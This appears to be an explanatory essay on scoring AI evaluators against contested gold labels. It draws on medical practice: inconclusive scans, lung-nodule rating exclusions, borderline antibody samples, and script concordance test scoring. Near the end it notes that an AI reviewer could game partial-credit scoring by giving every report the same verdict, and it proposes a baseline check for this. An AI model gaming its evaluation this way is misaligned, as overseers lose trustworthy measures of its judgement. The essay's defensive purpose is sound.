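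Shinkins and colleagues find few situations in which excluding inconclusive results is justified. They recommend handling these results as clinicians would and reporting them separately for people with and without the disease. They also describe a measure called effectiveness, the share of all results, including inconclusive ones, that are correct. In this example it is 84%, compared with 99% when the inconclusive scans are left out. Only 35% of the 1,156 studies covered by earlier reviews adequately reported whether there were any inconclusive results.

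An LLM judge that abstains is like an inconclusive scan, as is the panel of judges in *AURA-Eval* that tied on 17 items. In these cases the evaluator gives no verdict, though there may still be an accepted answer. A contested item has no accepted answer, and the next example is closer to this situation.

### Lung nodules rated in the middle

LIDC-IDRI is a public collection of chest CT scans from 1,010 cases. Up to four radiologists marked the nodules, which are small growths in the lung, and rated each from 1 (very unlikely to be cancer) to 5 (very likely). Researchers use these ratings to train and test AI classifiers that label a nodule benign or malignant. A rating of 3 supports neither label, so researchers often leave out nodules rated in the middle.

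Excluding nodules based on their ratings can remove a large share of them. *Predicting Lung Nodule Malignancies* (2018) removed 1,114 of 2,340 nodules, or 48%, because their average rating was 3. In *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae, airways and vessels* (2021), a similar rule removed 949 of 2,505, or 38%. *Diagnose Like a Radiologist* (2022) used the median rating instead and removed 612 of 2,557, or 24%. The three studies also prepared the data differently, so the choice of average or median doesn't explain the whole difference.

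*Uncertainty-driven training for three-dimensional calibrated lung nodule classification* (2026) continued the practice with a wider band, leaving out nodules with average ratings between 2.5 and 3.5 "to reduce label noise". It used only nodules that all four radiologists had rated, and 809 remained.

These rules depend on the middle of the ratings rather than their spread, so they aren't quite consensus filters. The table applies each rule to four hypothetical nodules.

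| Four radiologists' ratings | Drop an average of 3 | Drop a median of 3 | Drop averages from 2.5 to 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| 1, 3, 3, 4 | Benign | Dropped | Dropped |
| 2, 4, 4, 5 | Malignant | Malignant | Malignant |

The radiologists all find the first nodule indeterminate, so a gold set with "indeterminate" as a possible label could keep it. They disagree sharply about the second. The last nodule stays in the gold set as malignant even though one radiologist thought it was probably benign.

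*Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (2026) treats every radiologist's rating as a separate item and drops only the ratings of 3. The nodule rated 1, 1, 5 and 5 would appear four times, twice as lower risk and twice as higher risk, so a classifier that gave it the same label each time would be marked wrong twice. The paper warns against assuming that dropping the middle rating improves clinical reliability, because indeterminate cases matter in clinical practice.

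Another option is to keep the middle ratings and assign them all to one class. *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) counted ratings of 1 to 3 as benign, which gave 3,212 benign and 1,040 malignant labels. This keeps every rating, but a classifier that flags an indeterminate nodule as malignant is marked wrong even if the nodule is cancer.

The possible effect on accuracy is large. If a classifier matches 90% of the labels on the 1,945 nodules that *Diagnose Like a Radiologist* retained, its accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from 68% to 92%, depending on how it did on the other 612. More opinions from radiologists would not be enough to narrow this range, because the classifier is meant to detect cancer rather than predict radiologists' opinions.

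Biopsies and later scans could narrow the uncertainty, but LIDC-IDRI has few of them. *Faithful learning with sure data for lung nodule diagnosis* (2022) reports diagnosis data for 157 patients. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) used these records to identify 77 cancers confirmed by biopsy or surgery and 36 cases without cancer. Cancers make up 68% of the confirmed cases, compared with 33% of the nodules that *Diagnose Like a Radiologist* labelled benign or malignant. Doctors don't choose patients for biopsy at random, so accuracy on confirmed cases may also differ from accuracy on all nodules.

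### Antibody tests with and without borderline samples

*Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracy of COVID-19 antibody tests both with and without borderline cases. The study used 856 blood samples from a random survey of residents in a German district. Its reference was a laboratory test of how well each sample stopped an imitation of the virus from infecting cells. A value of 20 or more counted as positive.

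They then removed the 241 samples (28%) with values between 1 and 100, leaving only clear positives and clear negatives. They chose this range in advance and ran the comparison only once, to avoid picking a range that produced a dramatic result. In both analyses, they weighted the samples to represent the 4,185 people in the full survey.

| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, borderline samples removed | Increase in points |
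|---|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 2.3 |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% | 6.1 |
| In-house test (IgG) | 89.2% | 98.2% | 9.0 |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 10.6 |

Removing the borderline samples raised the sensitivity of every test, and the weakest test gained the most. The gap between the best and worst tests shrank from about 12 percentage points to 4. The two Roche tests also switched order, although the half-point difference between them after filtering could easily be due to chance. Specificity could not rise much because it was already about 99% or higher for all four tests.

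The filtered results were close to the manufacturers' and developers' own figures. Einhauser and colleagues suggest that the original evaluations had used similarly clear samples, because early in the pandemic most available positive samples came from patients with symptoms, some of them in hospital.

This is good evidence that removing borderline cases can inflate accuracy by several points, but the cases were borderline because of a measured value, not because experts disagreed. The reference may also have been wrong for some samples near the cut-off. If so, the antibody tests made fewer mistakes on the borderline samples than the table implies, for the same reason that wrong gold labels can lower an evaluator's score.

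### Testing people on agreed cases

In the United States, people who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer must pass regular proficiency tests. Federal rules require that at least three certified pathologists all agree on the category of each test slide, and that a tissue biopsy confirm any slide showing precancerous or cancerous changes.

Test-takers put each slide into one of four categories: unsatisfactory, normal or benign, low-grade abnormality, and high-grade abnormality or cancer. No category covers atypical cells of uncertain significance, a finding laboratories use in everyday work. Critics object that the test therefore leaves out a difficult part of the job.

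### Giving credit for a minority answer

The script concordance test is an examination that keeps the cases on which experts disagree. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) describes the format. Examinees read about a patient and a possible diagnosis, then receive a new piece of information and judge how it affects the diagnosis on a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 means no effect. A panel of experts answers the same questions.

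Under the usual scoring rule, the panel's most common answer earns one point. Any other answer earns the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most common one. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia in a patient with a cough and fever, then learns that the chest X-ray is normal. Fifteen experts might answer as follows.

| Effect on the diagnosis | Experts | Credit |
|---|---|---|
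| −2 (much less likely) | 3 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| −1 (less likely) | 9 | 9/9 = 1 |
| 0 (no effect) | 3 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| +1 (more likely) | 0 | 0 |
| +2 (much more likely) | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 15 experts chose −1, so an examinee who gives that answer would agree with a randomly chosen expert only 60% of the time but receives full credit. Dividing by the number of experts who chose the most common answer lets examinees score 100% even on contested items. This method needs only one answer from each examinee, whereas scoring against a soft label needs a set of probabilities.

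The rule can also reward opposite answers. If seven experts answer −1 (the diagnosis has become less likely), six answer +1 (more likely) and two answer 0, an examinee who answers −1 gets a full point and one who answers +1 gets 6/7 of a point. That is fair if both views are reasonable, but if the six experts misread the case, an examinee who agrees with them gets most of a point for repeating their mistake.

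Examinees might also earn points without any medical knowledge. Someone who answered 0 to every question would get 0.33 points on the first item and 0.29 (2/7) on the second. If 0 were the panel's most common answer on 40% of the items, and earned an average of 0.3 points on the rest, the examinee would score 58%.

In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) examined this strategy using data from an earlier test. They considered this and other problems too serious to recommend scoring examinees against a panel's combined answers. In a 2014 letter, *Script concordance tests*, they argued that strong conclusions about examinees require stronger evidence.

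Supporters of script concordance tests point out that scores rise with experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, fourth-year medical students averaged 68.9 and third-year students 64.0, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Thirteen general practitioners averaged 70.4 on a test where 105 students averaged 64.9. The test therefore seems to measure something people learn in medical training, but this doesn't rule out gaming, because experienced doctors could score higher than students even if a student who always answered 0 also did well.

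More direct support comes from another study, in which medical students wrote down the reasons for their answers. More than 99% of the answers that earned full or partial credit were backed by reasons that matched the experts', and 99% of those that earned nothing came from faulty reasoning. This suggests that partial credit usually goes to sound minority views rather than lucky guesses. But students who have to explain each answer can't easily game the test, so the result may not hold for an ordinary examination.

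### What AI testers can borrow

Testers of AI evaluators can adopt several of these practices without knowing the right verdict on contested items. They can publish a flow diagram showing how many items they sampled, labelled and dropped, with the reason for each exclusion. They can also treat an evaluator's abstentions like inconclusive scans, and count them according to what will happen to those items once the evaluator is deployed.

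Partial credit can also be used to score AI reviewers, but a reviewer could game it by giving every report the same verdict. Before scoring an AI reviewer against a panel's split verdicts, the consultancy should therefore calculate the score for marking every report acceptable, or every report "borderline" if the form has that option. If the AI reviewer's score is close to that, the test is a poor measure of its judgement.

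Other medical practices work only because doctors can learn the truth later. A biopsy can show whether an indeterminate nodule was cancer, even if four radiologists disagreed about the scan. *QUADAS-2* shows how long the wait can be with the example of early tests for multiple sclerosis, where researchers need about ten years of follow-up to be confident that everyone who will develop the disease has done so.

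Follow-up can also check some verdicts on AI work. If experts disagree about whether a program contains a serious bug, a later crash may show that it does. If they disagree about a forecast of battery prices, they can wait and see, although a sound forecast can still turn out wrong. Follow-up is much less useful when they disagree about whether a report should cite more sources or whether a joke is offensive, because no later event will settle a difference in standards.

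Even where follow-up is possible, it must be equally thorough for the items the evaluator accepts and those it rejects. *QUADAS-2* describes a study of a blood test for clots in the lung. Doctors scanned the lungs of patients who tested positive but only watched for later symptoms in those who tested negative. They could miss some clots in the second group, which would make the test look more sensitive than it was.

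The consultancy could easily make this mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are unacceptable, and the AI reviewer rejects 60 of these along with 40 good reports. Experts recheck all 100 rejected reports and find the 60 bad ones. The consultancy waits for clients to complain about the 900 accepted reports, and they notice only 10 of the 40 bad ones. The reviewer then appears to have caught 60 of 70 bad reports (86%), when it caught 60 of 100 (60%).

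To avoid this, experts should also recheck a random sample of the accepted reports. A sample of 90 would contain about four bad ones, which would correctly suggest that there are about 40 among all 900. But a sample that small could easily contain two or seven by chance, so the consultancy would need a larger one for a reliable estimate.
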